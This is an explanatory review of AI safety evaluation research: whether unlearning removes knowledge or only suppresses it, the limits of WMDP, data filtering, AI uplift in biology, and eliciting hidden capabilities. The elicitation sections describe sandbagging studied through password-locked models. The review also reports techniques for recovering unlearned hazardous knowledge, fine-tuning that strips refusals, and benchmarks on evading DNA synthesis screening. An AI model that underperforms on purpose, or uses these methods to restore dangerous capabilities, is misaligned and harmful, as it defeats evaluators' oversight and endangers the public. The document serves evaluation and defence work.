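Quantization rounds each weight to fewer digits so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. This teaches the model nothing, but it can undo unlearning. Unlearning methods are designed to change the weights as little as possible, to protect the model's other abilities, and rounding can erase such small changes.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues measured how often this brings answers back. They took questions that a model no longer answered correctly after unlearning and counted how many it got right after a recovery attempt. For direct questions put to Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

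| Method | Recovered by sampling | Recovered by quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.4% | 85.7% |
| NPO | 49.2% | 82.3% |
| RMU | 73.5% | 59.2% |
| PALU | 4.0% | 4.0% |

PALU, a 2026 method that targets the opening tokens of an answer, resisted both quantization and sampling. It also halved the model's score on a test of general reasoning. On a larger model, Qwen3-32B, quantization recovered none of PALU's forgotten answers, but sampling recovered 30%. None of the six methods in the study combined thorough forgetting with resistance to recovery and intact reasoning.

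The benchmark also includes indirect questions, such as asking which continent a person's country is on instead of asking for their nationality. Five of the six methods tended to show higher recovery rates on indirect questions than on direct ones. With gradient ascent on the Llama model, for example, sampling recovered 56%, compared with 42% for direct questions. Some of this could be guesswork, because a question about a continent has few possible answers.

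### Retraining on some of the facts

Further training is a stronger test, but if an unlearned model knows the forgotten facts after a tester trains it on them, the training may have taught it those facts again.

Deeb and Roger avoid this by splitting the facts. They have a model unlearn a set of independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events, then retrain it on four-fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so any improvement on the test facts must come from information still in the weights. Retraining on some of the facts undoes a general suppression of such facts, so the model can recall the test facts again too.

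They compare the result with the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the test facts ÷ accuracy of the original model on them

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, a version of gradient ascent, and training on wrong answers. They chose settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. On three sets of facts from pretraining (dates, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions), every recovery rate was above 88%.

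That figure includes lucky guesses, because the tests were multiple choice. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%. With four options, random guessing would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 42%. Counting only accuracy above chance, the unlearned model's recovery rate would be 80%, so most of the knowledge would still be there by either measure.

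The fourth set consisted of random birth years for invented people, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. The recovery rate on this set was still high for RMU but under 35% for the other two methods. As a control, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned the birth years, and it reached at most 31% accuracy. If the original model's accuracy was close to 100%, a recovery rate under 35% is about what a model without the information would achieve.

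They also built a model that was certain to contain hidden facts. They trained only the first half of its layers to store birth years, then only the second half to hide some of those years. Accuracy on the hidden years fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining on some of the hidden years raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

The test can show that information remains, but passing it doesn't prove the information is gone, because a method that hid every fact in a separate part of the network might also pass. The test also needs facts that can't be guessed from one another, so it can't measure whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

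Relearning doesn't require a sample of the forgotten facts. Doshi and Stickland trained their unlearned models on ordinary web text unrelated to the forget set. Unlearning had cut their Llama model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 71% to 3%, and this training raised it to 73%. Hu and colleagues found that relevant text helped. After gradient ascent, their model scored 25% on WMDP, the level of guessing. Training on general text about the subject raised the score to 48%, while training on gibberish left it at 25%.

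A smaller experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests how training on related text can bring back unlearned information that the text doesn't contain. They trained a model on lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced that pair. Next they trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The probability of "Mark" after "Anthony" rose, although "Mark" appeared nowhere in the new training data. The model eventually produced the pair in every test when the original lists had contained it seven times, but never when they had contained it once. The forget loss had made each name less likely without removing the association between them.

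*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) supports the idea that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts. Before any relearning, it measured how accessible the forgotten knowledge remained. This measure predicted which models would recover the most knowledge, with a correlation of up to 0.71 among models unlearned by the same method, but not which facts would return. If each fact had kept its own partial trace, the facts with the strongest traces should have returned first.

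### When multiple choice recovers and writing doesn't

Hu and colleagues measured recovery from RMU in two ways, using Zephyr-7B and WMDP. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the likelihoods of the answers. For written answers, they removed the options and had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 10.

| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 0.31 | 1.89 |
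| Then trained on related public text | 0.48 | 2.24 |
| Trained by someone who knew which layer RMU had altered | 0.40 | 4.84 |

The first round of training reversed 83% of the loss as measured by multiple choice, but 9% as measured by written answers. A tester who used only multiple choice would conclude that the unlearning had failed, while one who used only written answers would conclude that it had held.

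Most of the written replies just repeated one token. This repetition ruins a written answer but matters much less when a tester only compares the likelihoods of supplied answers. Training had restored the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones but had not fixed its writing.

In the last row, an attacker who knew which layer to repair recovered most of the lost written score with the same training text, so the broken writing did not mean the knowledge was missing. But multiple-choice accuracy was lower than after the first attempt, so the two measures rank the two attempts in opposite orders. To claim removal, a developer would have to show that the model passes both tests, each under the attack that recovers the most on that test.

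The scores for written answers also need some caution, because they reward relevance and fluency. In another run, the relearned model answered a question about smart-home security with a general essay on the subject, and GPT-4 gave it a 6. The original model's more specific answer got a 7. Part of the recovery in written answers is therefore that the model can again write coherently about the topic, which is less alarming than if it had recovered the particular facts.

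Multiple-choice and free-generation accuracy can also diverge during the unlearning itself. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, applied NPO to LLaVA, a model that reads both images and text. On text questions about the material to forget, multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 79%, while free-generation accuracy fell from 70% to 23%. Free-generation accuracy also fell from 69% to 23% on the material the model was supposed to keep, so NPO had damaged the model's writing in general rather than causing forgetting that multiple choice failed to detect.

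RMU's results on LLaVA also differed between tests. Multiple-choice accuracy on the material the model was meant to forget fell from 75% to 5% when the questions used pictures, but only from 80% to 74% when the same kind of question used text alone.

### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

The birth years in Deeb and Roger's study were easier to remove than facts from pretraining, and Chew and colleagues found the same with images. They had models unlearn real faces and landmarks, as well as invented ones that the models had learned by fine-tuning. Knowledge of the invented ones mostly disappeared within the first pass through the forget set, while knowledge of the real ones faded slowly.

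One reason is that a developer can, in principle, undo fine-tuning by restoring the earlier weights, but no earlier version of the model lacks a pretrained fact and keeps everything else. Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how a pretrained concept overlaps with the model's other knowledge, forgetting the concept makes the model lose some of that other knowledge.

TOFU and MUSE both rely on fine-tuned material, so a good score on them may be weak evidence that a method can remove what a model learned in pretraining. Even fine-tuned facts can survive unlearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained unlearned TOFU models on the forget set again, and models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training regained the answers quickly. Some improvement was inevitable because this training contained the answers, but a retrained model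 gained more slowly, which suggests that the unlearned ones had a head start. The paper's own method slowed the recovery, but not to the retrained model's pace.

*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) found leftover knowledge without changing the unlearned models' weights. It took science questions that the models had answered wrongly and reordered the answer options. The models answered 25% of these questions correctly in every new order, compared with 6% for a retrained model. On a second benchmark, the figures were 9% and 7%, so the effect isn't universal.

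### Is suppression enough?

Many safety uses of unlearning don't require removing the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioral suppression, its lowest level, and says that suppression is enough under standard conditions against people who can only send prompts. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. Hu and colleagues point out that prompt filters could stop a user from exploiting a model even after relearning.

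Doshi and Stickland's tests of RMU on the Llama model show how large the difference between the two standards can be. Unlearning cut the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 71% to 11%. The most successful of the rewordings and example prompts they tried, which require only a chat window, raised it to 21%, still below the level of guessing. Further training on ordinary web text raised it to 72%, so the model had kept almost all of the knowledge even though prompting didn't recover it.

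Nobody can try every prompt. Deeb and Roger note that RMU had resisted many automated attacks before people working by hand got harmful information out of a model treated with it. The other unlearned Llama model, treated with gradient ascent, went from 3% to 37% through prompts alone. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) therefore recommends attacking the weights, even when they stay private, as a stand-in for prompts that no tester has thought of. At least one attack succeeded against every unlearning method it tested, and fine-tuning was especially effective. Attacking the weights is a cautious test for a closed model, because an attacker limited to prompts may never find one that recovers as much knowledge as fine-tuning does.

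Suppression can also fail when the developer later changes the model. A company may quantize a model to serve it more cheaply, fine-tune it on new data, or let customers fine-tune it through a paid interface. The first two need no attacker, and each has brought back most of the forgotten answers in some of these experiments. A company that relies on suppression would have to repeat its tests on the version it serves, and again after each further change.

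## What do tests of dangerous knowledge measure?

Much of the evidence on unlearning comes from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Specialists wrote its questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are close to dangerous knowledge but harmless, so the test can be public. A high score shows that a model can pick out facts of this kind, but not that it could help somebody cause harm. Testers have studied whether models could do that with written problems, practical tasks and a laboratory trial.

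### A proxy that developers still use

The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions with four options each. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, note that it has become a common proxy for a model's ability to help with malicious use. Developers still report WMDP scores. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) assessed a coding model before Meta released its weights, and compared it with three open-weight models that were already available.

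| Test | What the model has to do | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Pick one of four options | 78.1% | 86.4% | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Mark every correct statement in a list | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |
| BioLP-Bench | Find the mistake in a laboratory protocol and describe it in writing | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
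| WMDP, cybersecurity | Pick one of four options | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Cybench | Solve a hacking challenge at least once in ten tries | 25.0% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 27.5% |

Question format explains part of the drop from WMDP to the other biology tests. Random guessing gets 25% on WMDP, but only about 6% when a model has to judge four statements separately and get them all right. On Meta's own biology questions, the four models also scored lower when several options could be correct (29–42%) than when only one was (70–77%). The two sets contain different questions, so differences in difficulty could also explain some of that gap.

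WMDP doesn't rank the models reliably either. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b tied on the biology questions, but gpt-oss-120b did 9 points better at finding mistakes in protocols, a difference well outside the margin of error. In cybersecurity, the order on WMDP was the reverse of the order on Cybench, apart from a tie. Cybench has only 40 challenges, so its ranking is uncertain, but it provides no evidence that the model with the most textbook knowledge is the best at hacking.

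Meta concluded that Code World Model adds no serious risk beyond that of models already in circulation. This is weaker than saying the model lacks dangerous knowledge, and a high WMDP score doesn't contradict it. But the conclusion depends on the tests ranking models correctly.

### Models that never read the material

Tests of unlearning on WMDP usually lack a comparison with a model that never learned the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made this comparison possible in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed documents on biology that could be misused.

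Their strongest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and cleared nearly half, so the filter removed about 5% of that stage's documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of other knowledge.

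Before using WMDP to compare these models, O'Brien and colleagues checked how much of it a model could answer without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%, close to the score of the unfiltered model, which had been trained only until it passed 50%.

They therefore made two cleaner versions of the test. The first keeps 868 of the 1,273 questions, leaving out the 405 that three other models had all guessed correctly from the options alone. Three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20 questions, so most of the 405 probably contained real cues. Some cues may remain, since Ovcharov found with the Ukrainian judges' exam that a stronger model can use cues that the filtering model missed.

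The second version has 1,076 questions and uses cloze scoring, corrected for length. It leaves out questions that make sense only when all the options are shown, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

### Two formats, two winners

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers apply to a finished model. Circuit breaking trains the model to scramble its hidden states on text about a forbidden topic and to keep them unchanged on other text. It works much like the unlearning method RMU.

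Both safeguards lowered the scores. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on multiple choice, and filtering gave slightly lower scores on cloze questions, where the filtered models did no better than chance. If a developer used only one of these formats, the format would therefore determine which safeguard they picked.

An open-book test suggests a reason for this reversal. The researchers had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well with the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did poorly even with it. If circuit breaking stops a model from making sense of biology in its prompt, it would also stop the model from comparing four biology answers. A filtered model could still read the options and use its general knowledge to rule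 some out. Cloze scoring removes that advantage, because the model can't compare the options.

Under this explanation, the lower multiple-choice score after circuit breaking doesn't mean the model knows less. The effects of further training support this. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, much as it had undone unlearning in Doshi and Stickland's experiments, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text related to the forbidden topics.

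One kind of tampering, altering the filtered models' hidden states, greatly raised their multiple-choice scores, but their cloze scores stayed low. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. This is plausible because they tuned the attack on only 32 questions, none of them from the test, which is far too few to teach the biology behind hundreds of others.

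The researchers also had another model rewrite WMDP's companion collection of biology documents with incorrect information, to teach models false biology. They expected training on the rewritten documents to make it even harder to teach the filtered models the real facts. Instead, it often raised those models' WMDP scores. False statements shouldn't teach a model true facts, although some true ones may have survived the rewriting. The researchers think that text resembling biology writing helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test. A rise in a WMDP score is therefore weak evidence that a model has gained dangerous knowledge, unless the cloze score rises too.

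O'Brien and colleagues tested small models without instruction tuning and measured only factual knowledge. A larger model might be able to work out some of the missing facts from the biology that wasn't removed.

### When the prompt supplies what training left out

The open-book results also show that a filtered model, though it hasn't learned the forbidden facts, can use them if a user or a search tool supplies them. Circuit breaking blocked this, and adding it to a filtered model combined the strengths of both methods. But no combination resisted an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the relevant text.

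O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the right search tool could often read the same material without the model, which limits how much the model adds. This argument is strongest for a single fact in a readable paper and weaker when the person has to understand a difficult paper or combine it with others, since a model can help with both.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried data removal on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters. The company removed cybersecurity material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push the limits of hacking ability.

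Moonshot also measured a version of the model trained without these cuts. In the test, the model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, and a task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeds (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
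| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The released model meets Moonshot's aim on this test because a rival open-weight model scores higher, but it is still very good at hacking.

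Removing data did much less here than in the biology experiment, for several possible reasons that Moonshot AI's comparison can't separate. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the cuts came too late to affect what Kimi K3 had already learned. The two tests also measure different things. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work best on precise facts that appear in few documents, whereas exploiting a software flaw draws on programming skills that Moonshot deliberately kept. The hacking test also gives the model the program's source code and a hint, which makes it more like the open-book test than the closed-book one.

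### From answering questions to doing the work

Marshall and colleagues distinguish between tests of what a model knows, tests of whether it can apply that knowledge, and studies of whether the model improves what people can do. They treat refusals separately.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests applied skill. It gave eight models three tasks: designing pieces of DNA that fit together, disguising DNA sequences from the safety checks that suppliers run on orders, and programming a laboratory robot. The models had tools such as a programming environment and, in some tasks, web search. A program scored the results and gave partial credit. Biologists with a doctorate or similar experience did the same tasks without AI, with up to five hours for each.

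| Task | Average score of the experts | Range of the models' average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 0.33 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Evading the safety checks | 0.22 | 0.39–0.78 |
| Programming the robot | 0.20 | 0.51–1.00 |

Liu and colleagues left refusals out of these scores, so the scores estimate what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. For somebody using a model that always refuses, the practical score would be zero. On the task about evading safety checks, three models refused every time and a fourth refused more than 90% of the time, so the range in the table comes from the other four.

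The gap between models and experts is probably smaller in real work. The experts had to write code for jobs that many biologists would do with a dedicated design program, and some of their errors were in the programming rather than the biology. The sample was also small, with only 9 to 13 experts attempting each task.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether success in simulation carried over to the laboratory. They had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write instructions for a real robot to join harmless pieces of DNA, while a human assistant set up the equipment, sent photographs and reported any error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three runs. The model did better than in simulation, perhaps because the assistant kept returning errors until the program ran, whereas in simulation the model didn't always check its own work. A model that fails the simulated test might therefore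 still be able to complete the job with a little help.

### Helping beginners at a computer

A model that can do a task may still be of little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest, either with several AI models from 2025 or with only ordinary internet access.

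Using the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted group as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63–6.87), but this is an odds ratio, and the probability of a right answer rose by a factor of about 3.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% alone and 27.7% with the models, above the experts' 22.2%.

On most of the benchmarks, though, the best model scored higher alone than the beginners did with its help. On a test of molecular biology, for example, models alone reached 49.2% and assisted beginners 25.3%. The beginners therefore didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability. The study also can't show how much the beginners understood, because they could do well by copying a model's answer. Copying is enough to pass a written test, but it doesn't teach someone to work with steady hands or notice when a cell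 culture looks unhealthy.

The models made no clear difference on one long virology problem, where assisted beginners scored 0.534 and unassisted beginners 0.582. Everyone had received the key research paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed the need to search the literature, something models do well. An accidental omission from the participants' instructions and some refusals also affected this result.

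### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

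The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, which together stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The risk ratio, the rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of its level without AI or raising it to more than two and a half times that level.

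The interval is wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It was too small to rule out an effect that would matter to a government.

Other results lean toward a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). When the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few participants had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group also got further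 through the procedures, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

So the same generation of models gave beginners a large advantage on computer tasks but no detectable advantage in completing the core laboratory work. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review these studies and conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks. They also warn against directly comparing estimates from such different tests. An odds ratio of 4.16 on written problems and a risk ratio of 0.79 for a chain of laboratory tasks measure different effects.

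Part of the problem in the laboratory was getting useful answers out of the models. They often gave participants who were assembling DNA the wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models available in the trial, scored 0.96 on the DNA design task in *ABC-Bench*, where it could write and run its own code. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that some failures came from how people used the models rather than from what the models could do. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching somebody handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

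The trial can't show how much current models would help. The participants mostly used models now more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes and guide a beginner better. Hong and colleagues say their results shouldn't be treated as a worst-case estimate, particularly once developers connect models to laboratory equipment or build easier tools around them. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis, according to which such trials understate the danger because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people assume. The trial also tested only beginners. Somebody with a biology degree would ask better questions and spot more errors, and might gain more from the same model.

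## How much effort must a low score survive before it shows inability?

A single success that luck can't explain proves that a model can do a task, but a failure proves much less, because another prompt, a tool or more tries might have worked. Testers therefore use prompts, tools, repeated tries, longer reasoning or fine-tuning to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. If the score stays low, that suggests other people couldn't do much better with the same effort, though someone with more money, better tools or a cleverer prompt might.

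### What a run of failures rules out

Repeated tries are the only kind of effort for which statistics gives an exact limit. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent tries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that *n* failures leave plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100 failures, the model could still have a 3% chance of success per try. At that rate, an attacker making 100 tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower this upper estimate of the attacker's chance to 5%, the tester would need about 5,800 straight failures, 58 times the attacker's number of tries. Extra tries help an attacker only if they can recognize a success. That is easy when they can see whether a program broke into a computer, but hard when the only check is weeks of laboratory work.

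This limit holds only for the prompt, tools, reasoning budget and weights used in the test, and no formula extends it to untried prompts. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't supply the capability itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary. It is hard to show that a model doesn't possess a capability, because there may be a reasonable prompt that works but that nobody has found.

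Fine-tuning can replace a long search for the right prompt. But if the score rises afterwards, the tester must determine whether the training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. The same problem arises when a model relearns something it was trained to forget.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

Testers usually don't know a model's true ability, so they can't tell whether their elicitation has reached it. A model may also underperform on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues got around the first problem by hiding abilities that they had already measured. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The natural measure of success is

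share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with the password − locked score)

Suppose a locked model scores 5% without the password and 85% with it. If elicitation raises the score without the password to 65%, the tester has recovered 75% of the hidden ability.

How much training was needed depended on the type of task. When the models had to write code, solve mathematics problems or explain a programming error, fine-tuning on one good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorize.

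The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their true ability, no matter how many examples there were. This is a problem when the model being tested may be better than any person or model available to write the examples. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions from such a test.

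Reinforcement learning doesn't need good examples because it rewards the model's own correct answers. It recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and explain errors. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked models imitated a model so weak that they rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

### Which methods recovered how much

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on models with hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover these abilities, but only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code. Editing the model's hidden states failed.

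Le and colleagues overturned that last result for multiple choice with a different kind of edit, which they tested on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The edit needs access to the weights and a few examples of the model answering honestly, but no further training. It recovered about as much as fine-tuning did.

| Method | Multiple choice | Written tasks |
|---|---|---|
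| Fine-tuning on good examples | 90–103% of the gap (Le and colleagues) | Most of the gap, often from one example (Greenblatt and colleagues) |
| Editing hidden states | 94–101% (Le and colleagues) | 92–105% on three code-specialized models, 39% on a general one (Le and colleagues) |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 0–3% (Le and colleagues) | No figure |
| Reinforcement learning | No figure | Most of the gap for code and for explaining errors, less for mathematics (Greenblatt and colleagues) |

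Figures above 100% mean that the model did slightly better after elicitation than with the password.

Fine-tuning isn't always the strongest method. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on multiple-choice questions. On two password-locked Mistral models, putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 51% and 58% accuracy, while fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers gave only 18–39%. This fits the earlier finding that multiple choice takes hundreds of training examples. Fine-tuning did better on a larger Mistral model that was simply told to answer wrongly, raising its MMLU score from 24% to 68%, while worked examples lowered it to 16%.

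Fine-tuning can also give very different results between runs. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model five times and got an average of 77% on school science questions, give or take 32 points. A tester who fine-tuned the model only once could have concluded that it knew little school science.

A low score can survive serious effort to raise it even when the model has the ability. Le and colleagues made a password-locked model harder to unlock by adding circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's hidden states. The model still did almost as well as the original when given the password, but without it, no method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap.

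The scoring format also changed the result. On a similar model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, editing hidden states seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues measured only the model's preference among the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers cut the recovery to 35%. The lower figure is closer to what someone who needs written instructions would get.

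Password-locked models are useful for checking an elicitation method. If a method can't recover an ability that the tester has hidden, its failure on a dangerous task is little evidence that the model lacks the ability. Passing the check is weaker evidence for the method than failing is against it, because real abilities may be hidden in other ways. Le and colleagues found that an edit developed on school science also recovered hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. But when an edit was developed on models told to give wrong answers, it recovered almost nothing from password-locked models. On a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

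### A developer plays the attacker

OpenAI made this kind of effort before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained more dangerous versions of the model. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data, strong training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking, where it could use a computer terminal.

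The training had a large effect where refusals had kept the score down. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even though the training had targeted that skill.

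Training for hacking made little difference, since the original model had never refused those tasks. The slight gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. In larger simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Many failures came from poor time management or giving up too early, and a few more hacking exercises didn't fix these general weaknesses.

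Wallace and colleagues also varied other kinds of effort. Taking the most common answer from several tries didn't improve the biology scores. In hacking, neither training on successful solutions nor letting the model choose among several possible next steps added more than four points. Retrying whole challenges was more promising, and they extrapolated that 367 tries would raise the success rate on professional challenges to 75%. A well-funded attacker might be able to make that many tries when looking for flaws in a copy of public software, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

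### What the comparison can support

The fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3 on almost every test OpenAI ran itself, and about the same as o3 on a set of outside biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats, so it concluded that gpt-oss was below that level too. That conclusion depends on the earlier judgment of o3 and on benchmarks that mostly use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

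OpenAI also wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would add to the danger from open-weight models already available. It compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but didn't fine-tune those models or give them the same tools, which favored gpt-oss. Where the fine-tuned gpt-oss only matched another model, the release probably added little danger, because the other model might have improved with the same treatment. Where gpt-oss led, as it did on a new test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, the lead could come from the model itself or from the extra effort spent on it.

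The test also can't show what gpt-oss will never do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that training on the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out might increase the model's capability further. OpenAI can't recall the weights, so later attackers can use methods and data that didn't exist in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues also warn that if each developer shows only that its model is slightly more capable than the last one, the small increases could still add up to a dangerous level of capability.

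### What developers promise

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that testing for open-weight releases should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues report that by 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were planning to use fine-tuning in their evaluations.

Outsiders would have trouble checking whether a developer has matched an attacker's effort, because companies' published safety frameworks are often vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these documents on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores are for risk management as a whole, not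 for promises about elicitation, but most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. If a company promises only to test a model "as appropriate", outsiders can't tell how much effort it will put into the testing.

Vague wording also makes a promise hard to enforce. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

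### What academic papers leave out

Academic studies rarely report enough about elicitation for a reader to interpret a low score. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that tested AI in fields including medicine, law, coding, education and science. They had the full text for about a quarter of them. For each setting, the table covers the papers for which it was relevant.

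| What the paper stated | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Whether reasoning was on, in the abstract | 2.2% |
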